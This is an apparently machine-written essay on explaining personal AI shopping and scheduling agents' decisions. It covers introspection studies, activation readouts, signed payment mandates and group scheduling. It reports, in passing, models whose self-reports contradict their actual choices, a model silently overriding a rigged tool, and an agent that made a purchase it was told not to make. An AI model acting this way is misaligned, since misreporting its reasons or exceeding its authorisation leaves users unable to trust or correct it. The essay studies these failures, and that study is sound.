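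An agent should therefore give its user the trade-off in dollars per decibel rather than as bare weights. To estimate that figure without relying on the model's report, the supplier can also have the agent choose one machine from each of about 50 pairs with varied prices and noise levels, then fit the weights to its choices.

### Good choices come before true reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open Qwen 3 models that had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). One character, Gregor Samsa, was choosing a washing machine. The researchers trained the models only on choices and tested both choices and reports during training.

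After 1,000 training steps, the largest model's choices already correlated at .82 with the planted weights, but its reports correlated at only about .25 with its choices. By 3,000 steps the correlations were .92 and .83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights. A supplier that tested only the purchases might have released the model at 1,000 steps, when its explanations were still almost useless.

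All the models learned to choose about equally well, but in the standard training runs, only the largest model's reports began to regain accuracy. The reports from the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their actual decision criteria, so these models tended to report the reverse of what they did. A user could not tell this from the reports alone.

Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain the reversal, but where the model stores the planted preferences may matter. A network computes in successive layers, and the more accurate version of the large model stored the preferences in earlier layers. When the researchers restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports became much more accurate. They suspect that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for later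 layers to put it into words.

The delay does not always occur. In Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the reports either became accurate at the same time as the choices or stayed poor. The delay also largely disappeared in one test where the large Qwen model wrote out some reasoning before it answered. That result is encouraging for agents that reason before they act, but it comes from a single training run.

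### Whether the report comes from the decision

A model's report of its decision criteria can be accurate by luck. Suppose a supplier trains its agent to tell users that it gives noise more weight than price, and the agent happens to choose that way. If an update changes how the agent chooses, the report will stay the same and become false. A grounded report comes from the same internal process as the decision, so a change in that process should change both.

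Atkinson and colleagues looked for grounding inside the network. They added a small set of new parameters to each of the two versions of the large model, one that reported poorly and one that reported well, to teach it one new character's preferences. They repeated this for 32 characters. They then estimated how much each part of the added parameters contributed to making the choice and to producing the report.

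This gave two long lists of numbers for each model. The similarity between the lists is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common. It averaged .34 for the models with faithful reports and .08 for those with unfaithful ones, a difference of .26 (95% confidence interval .16 to .36).

The researchers then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the full effect, which supports the idea that their choices and reports drew on the same stored preferences. However, the researchers sorted the models by accuracy, not by whether their reports were grounded in those preferences. Some of the accurate models had low similarity scores, so their reports may have been correct without drawing on the preferences behind their choices.

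The method is attractive because nobody has to understand the report to test it, but it is still far from a check on a real agent. The scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can separate groups of models but cannot reliably classify a single one. Within one model, similarity correlated only weakly with accuracy across 100 characters (.20). Users of a closed model also cannot run the test themselves, because it requires access to the network's parameters, which only the supplier has.

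The setting is also narrow. Each decision had two options and five numerical attributes, and a simple sum determined the right answer. A real purchase may involve dozens of listings, photographs, reviews and the stored remark about a light sleeper. It may also involve rules that are not weights, such as a $700 limit that excludes a $701 machine however quiet it is.

### Knowing a habit and knowing a cause

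Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show introspection in a strong sense. They argue that this would require a model to draw on something in its internal state that the input alone would not reveal, and to represent that state as its own. When they re-examined earlier experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal states, simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models.

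That objection does not apply to the planted preferences, because the model can't guess random weights from the question. But Singh and colleagues raise another possibility, which Plunkett and colleagues had already acknowledged. The model may be reporting knowledge about its preferences that it stored during training, without monitoring the decision as it happens.

This distinction matters a great deal when a user wants to understand a single purchase, but hardly at all when they want to correct the agent's general taste. A person may know that they tend to overspend on quiet appliances without noticing that a shop display led them to choose a particular one. Similarly, an agent might correctly report from stored knowledge that it pays $20 per decibel of noise reduction, even if it bought a particular machine because of its place on the page.

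Models may have no advantage over outsiders in learning their own habits. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Each was trained on evidence about itself and, separately, on evidence about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. This fits the simulatability results, where explanations from an uninvolved model were nearly as useful as those from the model being explained.

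### Turning internal states into plain language

Researchers can try to read a model's internal state directly instead of asking the model. At each point in a text, the network's state is a long list of numbers, called an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to turn an activation into a paragraph of English and another to rebuild the activation from that paragraph. The two train together, and the first receives a higher reward when the second rebuilds the activation more accurately. The paragraphs preserved 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

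In one case that resembles an agent's work, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The readouts suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own figure. A separate method of tracing influence through the network supported this. A user whose agent had ignored a price from a shop's website would want to know if it had relied on its own figure instead.

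However, many details in the readouts are false or unsupported. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked readouts from four publicly released readers against the texts the models had been processing. Depending on the reader, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the assertions. Yet a judge given only the readouts answered classification questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. A readout of the washing machine decision might therefore correctly indicate that the model was considering noise, but also mention a brand that was not on the page.

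These error rates concern the text, which anyone can check, but nobody can check a claim about the model's motives in the same way. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that rebuilding an activation from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is true. Similarly, an order number lets a shop find a purchase without describing what the customer bought.

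A more recent version, from Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), makes fewer false claims after a short final stage of training that rewards true statements and penalises false ones. Bazzani and Mossing also found that readouts can reveal information the model cannot report when asked. Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's age group or native language from readouts of its own activations than from the writing itself.

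They had less success identifying causes. They showed the model multiple-choice questions with a mark beside one option. On the last question the mark was misleading, and they tested whether readouts could reveal if it had caused a wrong answer. Neither their improvements nor longer training raised the score beyond its early level. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

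Karvonen and colleagues reached a similar result on a larger scale. They asked an AI investigator to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. It scored 0.814 with the transcript alone and 0.808 with both the transcript and the readouts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 479 changes that altered the behaviour, the cause appeared explicitly in the readouts for three.

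Two other kinds of tool did not help either. One, the activation oracle, answers specific questions about an activation. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that its answers come without any measure of confidence. In their tests on finding a secret word, the most reliable method was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one. A supplier could list price, noise, brand and page position as possible reasons for a purchase, but nobody has shown that this works.

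For now, the supplier's investigators can best use readouts to find possible causes, which they then test. These tests are often affordable. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, a complete investigation with 5 to 15 prompt changes cost about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, which is reasonable for a disputed $640 purchase.

### Factors with no everyday name

Better readouts would still produce ordinary English, and some of what drives a model may not fit into it. The argument runs as follows:

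1. During training, a model comes to rely on whatever features improve its results, whether or not people have a name for them.
2. Some of those features match no familiar word or short phrase.
3. A lay user can follow only a short explanation in familiar terms.
4. Such an explanation must either leave an unnamed feature out or replace it with the nearest familiar one.
5. In both cases, it misstates what drove the choice.

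If all this is right, some decisions have no explanation that is both faithful and easy to follow. For example, an agent might prefer listings with a certain mix of sentence length, photo style and word order because that mix tended to go with satisfied customers in its training. If the agent told its user that it chose a product because it looked better made, the user would understand the explanation, but it would be wrong.

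*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and proposes inventing new words that both can use. In its demonstrations, one new word controls the length of a model's answers and another makes the answers more varied. This shows that a new word can steer a model, but people already have the concepts of length and variety, so the demonstrations are weak evidence that new words would work for concepts people lack.

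Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a better reason to take the argument seriously. They note that a model trained to have a hidden trigger may be unable to describe it, even when other methods can detect it. They call the wider worry speculative, and the problem had not hindered their own investigations.

A decision criterion with no familiar name may still have a short explanation, because people can often describe things they have no name for. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a small computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts. Few people would have guessed that the input names caused the error, but one sentence is enough to explain it. However, the researchers had filtered out behaviours without a concrete cause. They also mention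 unstable effects, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit, and they do not expect any property that people can currently describe to predict these effects.

An explanation can also leave out a feature without seriously distorting the decision. If an unnamed feature shifts the scores of A and B by one point, B still wins by seven, and "B is quieter" remains a fair summary. The omission matters only when the unnamed feature changes the decision or contributes heavily to it.

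The strongest reply for a personal agent is that household choices mostly depend on things people already have words for, such as price, noise, size and delivery date. The hidden influences in the shopping experiments, such as a product's place in the top row and a sponsor's payment, can also be described in everyday words. The agent may fail to mention them, but not because the user lacks the words to understand them.

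The experiments support this reply less than they seem to, because researchers can vary only the features they have thought of. Plunkett and colleagues described every option by five named attributes, so little else could affect the choice. In the mock shop ACES, the statistical model of the agents' choices included a fixed amount for each product, which could include the effects of a photo, a brand or something nobody has identified.

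A supplier can measure how much an agent's explanations leave out. It could vary the named features at random over many test purchases, fit weights to some of the choices and use those weights to predict the rest. If the weights correctly predicted 95 of 100 choices between washing machines, unnamed features and chance together would account for only the other five, and a short explanation based on price and noise would usually be adequate. For sofas that the agent picks from photographs, the weights might correctly predict only 60 of 100 choices. The agent should then tell the user that it can't fully explain its preference, and show the pictures before it buys anything.

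## Decisions made by explicit rules and recorded step by step

If price and noise predict 95 of an agent's 100 choices between washing machines, the supplier could have a short program compare the machines instead of the language model, giving price and noise the same weights. The model would still read the request, search the shops and report back, but the reason for the choice would come from a calculation that anyone can repeat. The supplier could also have the software record each step as it happens, so that the account of what the agent did doesn't depend on the model either.

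### Letting a program choose

Before reading any listings, the language model turns the request into a table of limits, which rule a machine out, and weights, which rank the rest. The program discards every machine above the limit, scores the others and picks the one with the highest score. With the $700 limit and the earlier weights of −40 for price and −60 for noise, B scores −40 and A scores −48, so B ranks higher.

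The program can explain its choice with the same arithmetic. Each extra dollar lowers a machine's score by 0.2 points, so B, which led A by 8 points, would have lost if its price had been more than $40 higher, above $680. Each extra decibel lowers the score by 4 points, so B would also have lost if it had been louder than 50 decibels. The program that made the choice computes these thresholds itself, whereas language models are poor at stating them for their own choices. It can also list every machine it ranked and how far each one fell short, so it can answer "why not machine C?" for any machine the search found.

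The model fills in the table before the search, so it can't choose weights to suit a machine in the results. The program ignores a machine's place on the page, except that a machine the search never reached gets no score. A supplier that wanted to favour A in the ranking would have to add an explicit number, such as a bonus of 10 points. That bonus would lift A from −48 to −38, enough to beat B, but an auditor with access to the code could find it.

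### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using models that people can follow instead of black boxes with explanations attached. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and the reader can't tell which ones.

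Even close agreement between two models' answers would not show that they use the same features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Weights that a supplier fits to a shopping agent's choices can mislead in the same way. If one brand makes most of the quiet machines, an agent that chose by brand would appear to choose by noise level.

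Rudin calls it a myth that people must accept black boxes to get accurate predictions from structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and past offences. Three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests about as well as COMPAS does. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data. People are also more likely to make mistakes when they use complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and if people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain an error.

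Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard describe a debate in medicine in which several authors expect more interpretable systems to be less accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a later statement of Rudin's position, calls for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions "if possible", which allows for cases where nobody can build one. Choosing a sofa from photographs may be such a case.

Another objection is that an imperfect explanation can still be useful. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends explaining complex models after training them, at least in science, while acknowledging that studies have found limitations in current methods. A physicist who ignores air resistance still learns something about falling stones, and people may learn from a simplified account of a model in a similar way. This defence is reasonable for a scientist who wants to understand a general pattern,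 but it helps less with a single $640 purchase, because the user needs to know whether the explanation of that purchase is right.

Rudin's argument seems sound for washing machines, because their features are few and have names. If the program and the language model choose different machines in five purchases out of 100, the supplier can ask users which of the two they would rather have. But her argument covers only the comparison of machines, not an interpretable way to turn "a quiet washing machine" into numbers.

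### Filling in the table

If the language model enters "quiet" as a limit of 55 decibels, the program buys A. If the model enters it as a value of $20 for each decibel of noise reduction, the program buys B at any price up to $680. If the model enters it as a rule to choose the quietest machine within the budget, the program buys B at any price up to $700. The calculation and its explanation would be exact in each case, but the choice between A and B would depend on how the model interpreted "quiet", which the program can't explain.

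An opaque step remains in the model's reading, but the result is now one line in a table instead of a calculation spread across a network. This is still an improvement, because the user can see "I will pay up to $20 more for each decibel" before the purchase and change it, and the correction will apply to the dishwasher too. The model can also make copying errors. If it enters B's noise as 48 decibels when the page gives 58, the program will rank B using the wrong figure, so the table should link each figure to the page it came from.

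Many users don't know what a decibel is worth to them, so a supplier could ask them to choose between imaginary machines instead. Suppose a user would pay $60 more for a machine that is 4 decibels quieter, but not $100 more. That puts the value of a decibel between $15 and $25. B costs only $13.33 more per decibel avoided, so it is the better choice anywhere in that range and the agent can stop asking. The price at which B would have lost to A is somewhere above $650, and the agent should report it as a range because the agent can't determine it exactly. If the answers had put the value of a decibel between $10 and $15, the better choice would depend on the user's exact value, so the agent should show both machines and let the user pick.

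This procedure assumes that people answer consistently, which they often don't. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that stating preferences takes effort and that cognitive biases make the answers vary with context. A user who reads about a neighbour's noisy machine on Monday may value quiet more that day than on Friday.

### A planner between two language models

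COMPASS, a system built by Vázquez and colleagues, divides the work in a similar way. A language model reads a description of a job, such as a building site with three robots and one human worker, and rewrites it in the fixed format that a planning program requires. The program decides who should do what, balancing cost against the chance of success. A language model then explains the plan. COMPASS chooses the explanation's tone, format and level of detail based on the reader's profile, estimates of the reader's attention and understanding, and the explanations that similar readers have accepted.

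The researchers tested the first step on 20 versions of the building site and 20 of a farming job. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 always produced a file that the planner could read. All the farming files led to workable plans. For the building site, all 20 of DeepSeek's files led to workable plans, but only four of GPT-5's and four of Gemini's did.

Vázquez and colleagues blame incomplete descriptions rather than the models. In one version, for example, nobody on the site could do the finishing work. That explanation fits poorly with DeepSeek's perfect score. If all three models worked from the same descriptions, DeepSeek may have filled the gaps with its own assumptions. For a shopping agent, failure would be safer, because a program that stops for lack of a noise limit makes the agent ask the user, whereas with an invented limit the agent goes straight to a purchase.

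The researchers also showed explanations to 32 people, asked what changes they wanted, and showed them a new version. For the building site, the 13 non-experts raised 16 of their 39 ratings of detail, tone and format, lowered 13 and left 10 unchanged. The 15 AI experts raised 21 ratings and lowered 10. The four experts in finance and management raised three and lowered seven, but four people are too few to support a conclusion. Of the 19 participants whose first explanation was supposed to be detailed, 12 described it as a summary.

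These gains, for explanations that people had helped to specify, are modest and concern style. None of the study's four research questions covered whether the explanations described the plans correctly. A language model writes the final text, so it could misreport a plan that the program computed correctly. A shopping agent can avoid this by having ordinary code insert the scores and the $680 threshold into a prepared sentence.

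### What the record should contain

The ranking program's explanation covers only the comparison. To learn what the agent did before and after the comparison, the user needs a record with at least four kinds of entry.

| Entry | Example | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | One washing machine, up to $700, until Friday | Whether the agent was allowed to buy |
| Search | The search terms and the pages opened | How widely the agent looked |
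| Prices seen | A at $560 and B at $640, with the time | Whether the comparison used the right figures |
| Action | The order for B and a payment of $640 | Whether the charge matches the order |

Each recorded price needs a timestamp because shops change their prices. If A drops to $500 the next day, a comparison that was accurate will look like a mistake unless the record includes the old price.

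Ordinary users are starting to get parts of such a record. *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes a page in Google's digital wallet that lists the purchases a user has made through Gemini, Google's AI assistant. This list helps users spot an unexpected charge, but a user who wants to know about machine A also needs the searches and the prices of the machines the agent rejected.

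A disputed purchase can also be hard to explain because several companies each hold part of the record. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The shop may have accepted a standing permission from weeks earlier and never received the new instruction.

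In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

### Signed payment authorisations

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an attempt to build such a chain for purchases. It relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to produce a code from a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the document and whether it has changed since.

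AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls its signed authorisations mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, meaning that it sets limits on a future purchase, or closed, meaning that it approves a particular one. If the user is asleep when the agent buys the washing machine, the signatures follow in this order:

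| Stage | Who signs | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent buys | The user | Open mandates with the limits, such as one washing machine for up to $700, and the agent's public key |
| At the checkout | The shop | The order it is offering, such as machine B for $640 |
| Before payment | The agent | Closed mandates that accept this order and the payment for it |
| After the checks | The shop and its payment processor | Receipts that accept or reject the mandates |

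The user approves the open mandates on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model. Otherwise, the agent could show one limit and get a signature for another. The shop then checks the order against the limits in the checkout mandate, and the company that supplies the card details checks the payment mandate before releasing them. Both checks must also run on ordinary code. The closed mandates contain a hash of the shop's offer, a short value that changes if anyone alters the offer, so nobody can reuse the approval for a different machine.

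A user who is present does not need open mandates, because they see machine B and its price on the trusted surface and approve the closed mandates directly. AP2 also lets the parties rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential, but this evidence depends more on the provider's honesty.

### What a dispute could establish

If the shop charges $640 for B but delivers A, its signature on the offer for B settles the dispute. If the agent pays $740, the open payment mandate proves that the user's limit was $700 and that a company later in the process failed to enforce it. In the shirt case, the user would never have signed a mandate to buy, so a shop that follows AP2 would have to refuse the order, though a shop that accepts a stored card outside the protocol could still accept it.

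Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets open standards, lists the questions that have to be answered in a dispute: what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. None of these questions concerns why the agent picked one option over another. The mandates for the chosen option need not mention the alternative, and they give no basis for a claim by a user who would have been happy with that alternative.

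AP2 allows new kinds of limit as long as someone defines how to check them. "At most 55 decibels" could be one, because the shop can compare it with the specification of the machine it is selling. "As quiet as the budget allows" could not, because the shop would have to know about every other shop's machines. A mandate can therefore enforce a limit but not a preference, so it can't replace the ranking program. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) similarly notes that a traveller who asks for a holiday under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it.

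Signed records make disputes easier to settle, but not always in the user's favour, because the record depends on how the language model reads the request. AP2 leaves the shopping agent to work out what the user wants and write the mandate, and treats the method as outside its scope. If the agent writes $7,000 instead of $700 and the user approves it without checking, the signature becomes evidence against the user.

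AP2 also does not specify how long companies must keep the mandates, how an investigator obtains them or how anyone should decide the dispute.

### Who uses it

In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 of AP2, which added purchases in the user's absence, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance. AP2's documentation still described that version in August. Descriptions of "intent" and "cart" mandates, such as PayPal's, use names from the earlier version. A FIDO Alliance working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa is now developing specifications, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a related framework by Mastercard and Google for proving what a user approved.

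AP2 reached Google's Gemini on 17 November 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that Gemini can now use AP2, starting in the US, to pay with tokenised cards, which replace the real card number with a substitute. The Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, but that figure doesn't show how many let it pay. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Google is working with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and users can set a hard spending cap in advance and receive receipts.

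Other companies, including Meta, Stripe, Shopify and Walmart, are writing a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card specifications, has drafted a framework that would let banks and shops see what the consumer authorised. They don't routinely exchange that information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). A single protocol is unlikely to win, according to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026). A user with two agents may therefore have two kinds of evidence.

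### Which questions get an answer, and at what cost

The ranking program and the record answer different parts of the five questions a user might ask about a purchase.

| The user asks | Ranking program | Record with signed mandates |
|---|---|---|
| What did you do? | Only which machines it ranked | Yes, for every step the software logged |
| Why is this a good choice? | Yes, if the table fits the user's wishes and the listings are accurate | Only that the purchase was within the limits |
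| What made you choose it? | Yes, from the completed table onwards, but not why the model filled it in that way | No, though it can rule out reasons based on pages the agent never opened |
| What would have changed your mind? | Yes, such as a price for B above $680 | Only what would have broken a limit, such as a price above $700 |
| What will you do next time? | Yes, if the supplier keeps the same table and program | Only what the agent may do while a permission lasts |

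The ranking program's main drawback is its inflexibility. A sum of weights can't express that noise matters only if the machine runs at night, and it ignores a review that reports broken doors unless someone adds a row for it. Every extra row makes the explanation longer. A compromise is to let the language model read the reviews and stop a purchase, but not change the ranking. The user would then have to trust the model's own explanation only when it stopped a purchase.

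The record's larger drawback is the loss of **privacy**. A full log of the washing machine purchase may include the remark about a light sleeper, and a log of the dinner would include messages from three friends who never agreed to be recorded. AP2 reduces what outsiders learn by requiring the agent to show each party only the limits it needs to check. If the $700 limit is only in the payment mandate, the shop doesn't have to see it and can't raise its price to match. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a shop that also processes its own payments may see the limit. Deleting the log early would protect the user further but destroy the evidence for a later dispute.

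Reading the table and approving the mandate both take the user's time. Two separate requests would make the user more likely to approve without thinking, so the supplier should put them on one screen: "One washing machine, up to $700. I will pay up to $20 more for each decibel of quiet." For the dishwasher, the user can keep the $20 weight and set only a new limit. For toothpaste, a spending cap and a log are probably enough.

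## Explaining arrangements that involve other people

A ranking program could pick an evening for the dinner much as it picks a washing machine, but the user would have more trouble checking the result. Anyone can look up the price and noise level of machine B. The choice of evening depends on what the three friends, Priya, Tom and Leah, have told the agent about their week, and some of that may be private. The choice also affects the friends as well as the user.

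### An evening that is nobody's first choice

Suppose the agent turns everyone's messages into scores from 0 (impossible) to 10 (ideal). Leah's medical appointment rules out Wednesday, which leaves three evenings.

| | Tuesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Priya | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Tom | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Leah | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| **Total** | **22** | **25** | **23** |

The agent chooses Thursday, although it is nobody's first choice. The user goes to the gym on Thursdays and is free on Friday, so they may well ask why the agent didn't choose Friday. The agent could explain its choice of a washing machine by referring to the user's own wishes. Here, though, the user would prefer Friday, and the agent chose Thursday because Friday suits Priya and Tom badly.

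The choice of day also depends on the rule for combining people's preferences. Counting first choices would have produced a tie between Tuesday and Friday, and an agent that considered only its user's preferences would have insisted on Friday. The explanation "Thursday suited the group best" is therefore incomplete unless the user knows that the agent added up the scores and gave all four people equal weight.

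The agent guessed one of the scores. It gave Thursday a 5 on the user's behalf because it assumed the gym session could move. If the session were fixed, the user's score would be 0, Thursday's total would fall to 20, and Friday would have the highest total, 23. The agent can explain this while revealing almost nothing about the friends: "I assumed your gym session could move. If it can't, Friday is the best evening."

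### The Electric Elves

Researchers ran into these problems long before language models could write emails. From June to December 2000, almost a dozen software assistants called Electric Elves ran around the clock in an office at the University of Southern California, each serving one person. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the assistants rescheduled meetings, ordered meals, found speakers for research meetings and posted their users' locations on a web page. According to USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace*, when GPS showed that Milind Tambe, the team's leader, was stuck in traffic after a trip to the airport, his assistant had his meeting postponed without any action from him.

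An early version learned from its user's past answers. It used one decision tree, a branching set of rules, to choose an action and another to decide whether to ask the user first. If the user didn't reply within five minutes, the assistant acted on its own. Scerri and colleagues describe some of the results as "dramatic failures". Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. It also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Another assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its user didn't reply in time. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

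Better explanations would not have prevented the 50 delays. The assistant was correctly applying the rule it had learned, so it could have given a faithful reason for each one, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

Scerri and colleagues therefore included the cost to the group in the decision. In their model, the value of a decision at time *t* is

value = EQ(t) − W(t)

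EQ is the expected quality of the decision, which depends on who makes it, and W is the penalty for keeping the others waiting. The assistant can then plan a sequence of steps, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting to gain time, and deciding alone if no answer comes.

The agent could use the same reasoning to decide whether to ask the user about the gym. Suppose the user's decision would be worth 10 and the agent's own 6, and each hour of delay reduces either value by 1 because the friends are waiting. If there is a 75% chance that the user answers after two hours, and the agent decides alone if no answer comes, asking is worth 0.75 × (10 − 2) + 0.25 × (6 − 2) = 7, compared with 6 for deciding at once. If the chance of an answer were below 50%, the agent should decide at once. Its explanation would then need to include something like "you rarely answer during work, and your friends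 were waiting", which the user could correct.

Scerri and colleagues judged that their revised assistants consistently made sensible choices about when to hand over control. Users still wanted a say, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions.

In *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) look back at a project they designed to study coordination between software agents, and list privacy and social norms among the issues they had not anticipated. The AI Incident Database's *Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms* states more bluntly that the assistants violated their users' privacy and could not respect the norms of the office.

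Later work from Tambe's group, *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)* by Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues, proposes a quantitative framework for the privacy that people lose when their assistants cooperate. Small disclosures add up, which makes the loss harder to measure. If Leah turns down one Wednesday, the user learns very little, but if she turns down six in a row, the user may suspect that she is having a course of treatment.

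In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) studied trust among test users of CALO, another assistant that adapted to its users. They argue that people are unlikely to adopt such assistants unless they trust what the assistants do. When an agent arranges a dinner, its user's trust is only part of the problem, because Priya, Tom and Leah did not choose the agent that is writing to them.

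### Choosing among true reasons

In *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) argue that people need explanations even more when a decision covers several people. Someone who asks for the fastest route knows what the system is trying to achieve, but when a decision is shared, the user often doesn't know the goal because it also depends on other people's preferences.

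In one of their examples, an app proposes that Bob share a taxi with Alice. His ride will take 30 minutes and cost $25, and the taxi will drop Alice off first, which may annoy him. The app could tell him any of the following:

- Alice's destination is on his way and adds only 5 minutes.
- Alice is paying $30.
- Dropping him first would add 15 minutes to Alice's trip.
- Alice teaches at 8 am and would be late.
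- Sharing saves him $10.

All five can be true, but the second reveals what Alice pays and the fourth reveals where she has to be at 8 am. The last reveals nothing about her, but it doesn't explain the order of the stops.

Kraus and colleagues propose that software generate possible explanations and then predict which one will most satisfy the particular user. They assume that all the candidates are true, and they list privacy and the ethics of concealment as considerations. Choosing by satisfaction is still risky, because the app may learn that Bob stops complaining when it mentions the $10, and he will never find out that the order of the stops depended on Alice's class. A personal agent should first discard any explanation that misleads its user or reveals a friend's private information, then choose the one its user is likely to prefer.

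### Why Edith did not get her Thursday

*Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues, 2022) describes a working system for a related problem at the bank J.P. Morgan, where employees had to share a limited number of desks. Its method, EXPRES, explains why a finished schedule didn't meet someone's preference.

In their example, eight employees share five desks, and Edith wants to know why she can't come in on Thursday, her preferred day. The bank ranks four kinds of wish:

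1. a minimum number of days in the office
2. a desk on the day of an important meeting
3. a desk on the same day as a colleague in the same working group
4. a preferred weekday

For each of the five people who have a desk on Thursday, EXPRES looks for a wish that the timetable fulfilled and that ranks at least as high as Edith's. If several wishes qualify, it picks the set with the lowest sum of ranks, so that it cites the most important ones. George, Bob and Charlie have desks because of their minimum number of days, Alice because of a meeting and Fei because of a working group, so the ranks add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 8.

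If Alice's meeting is confidential, EXPRES can cite her working group instead, which raises the sum to 9. Pozanco and colleagues call this explanation "sound" too, since working groups also outrank preferred days. But their definition doesn't require the reason to have made a difference. If Alice had left the working group, she might well have kept the desk because of her meeting. If so, "Alice has the desk because of her working group" justifies the timetable but isn't faithful. "Alice had a reason that ranks above a preferred day" is true and also keeps the meeting confidential.

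Pozanco and colleagues asked 10 people who make such timetables to write explanations for two imaginary employees. They took about three minutes each, while EXPRES took less than a second, and none of their explanations accounted correctly for every desk. The researchers then showed 28 other employees six explanations per case, three by EXPRES and three by people, and asked them to pick the three most satisfying. EXPRES received 55 of the 84 choices for one imaginary employee, Edith, and 51 of 84 for the other.

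The most popular human explanation, that too many team members had requested Thursday, was also the vaguest. In both cases it received more votes than one of the three EXPRES explanations, so some readers apparently didn't mind losing the detail. The researchers left it to later work to establish whether any of the explanations made people happier with their timetable.

In simulations with 10 employees, EXPRES also failed to find an explanation in about 35% of the problems where the unmet wish was for a minimum number of days. No other wish ranks above that one, and when too few people had got their minimum, EXPRES had no fulfilled wish to cite.

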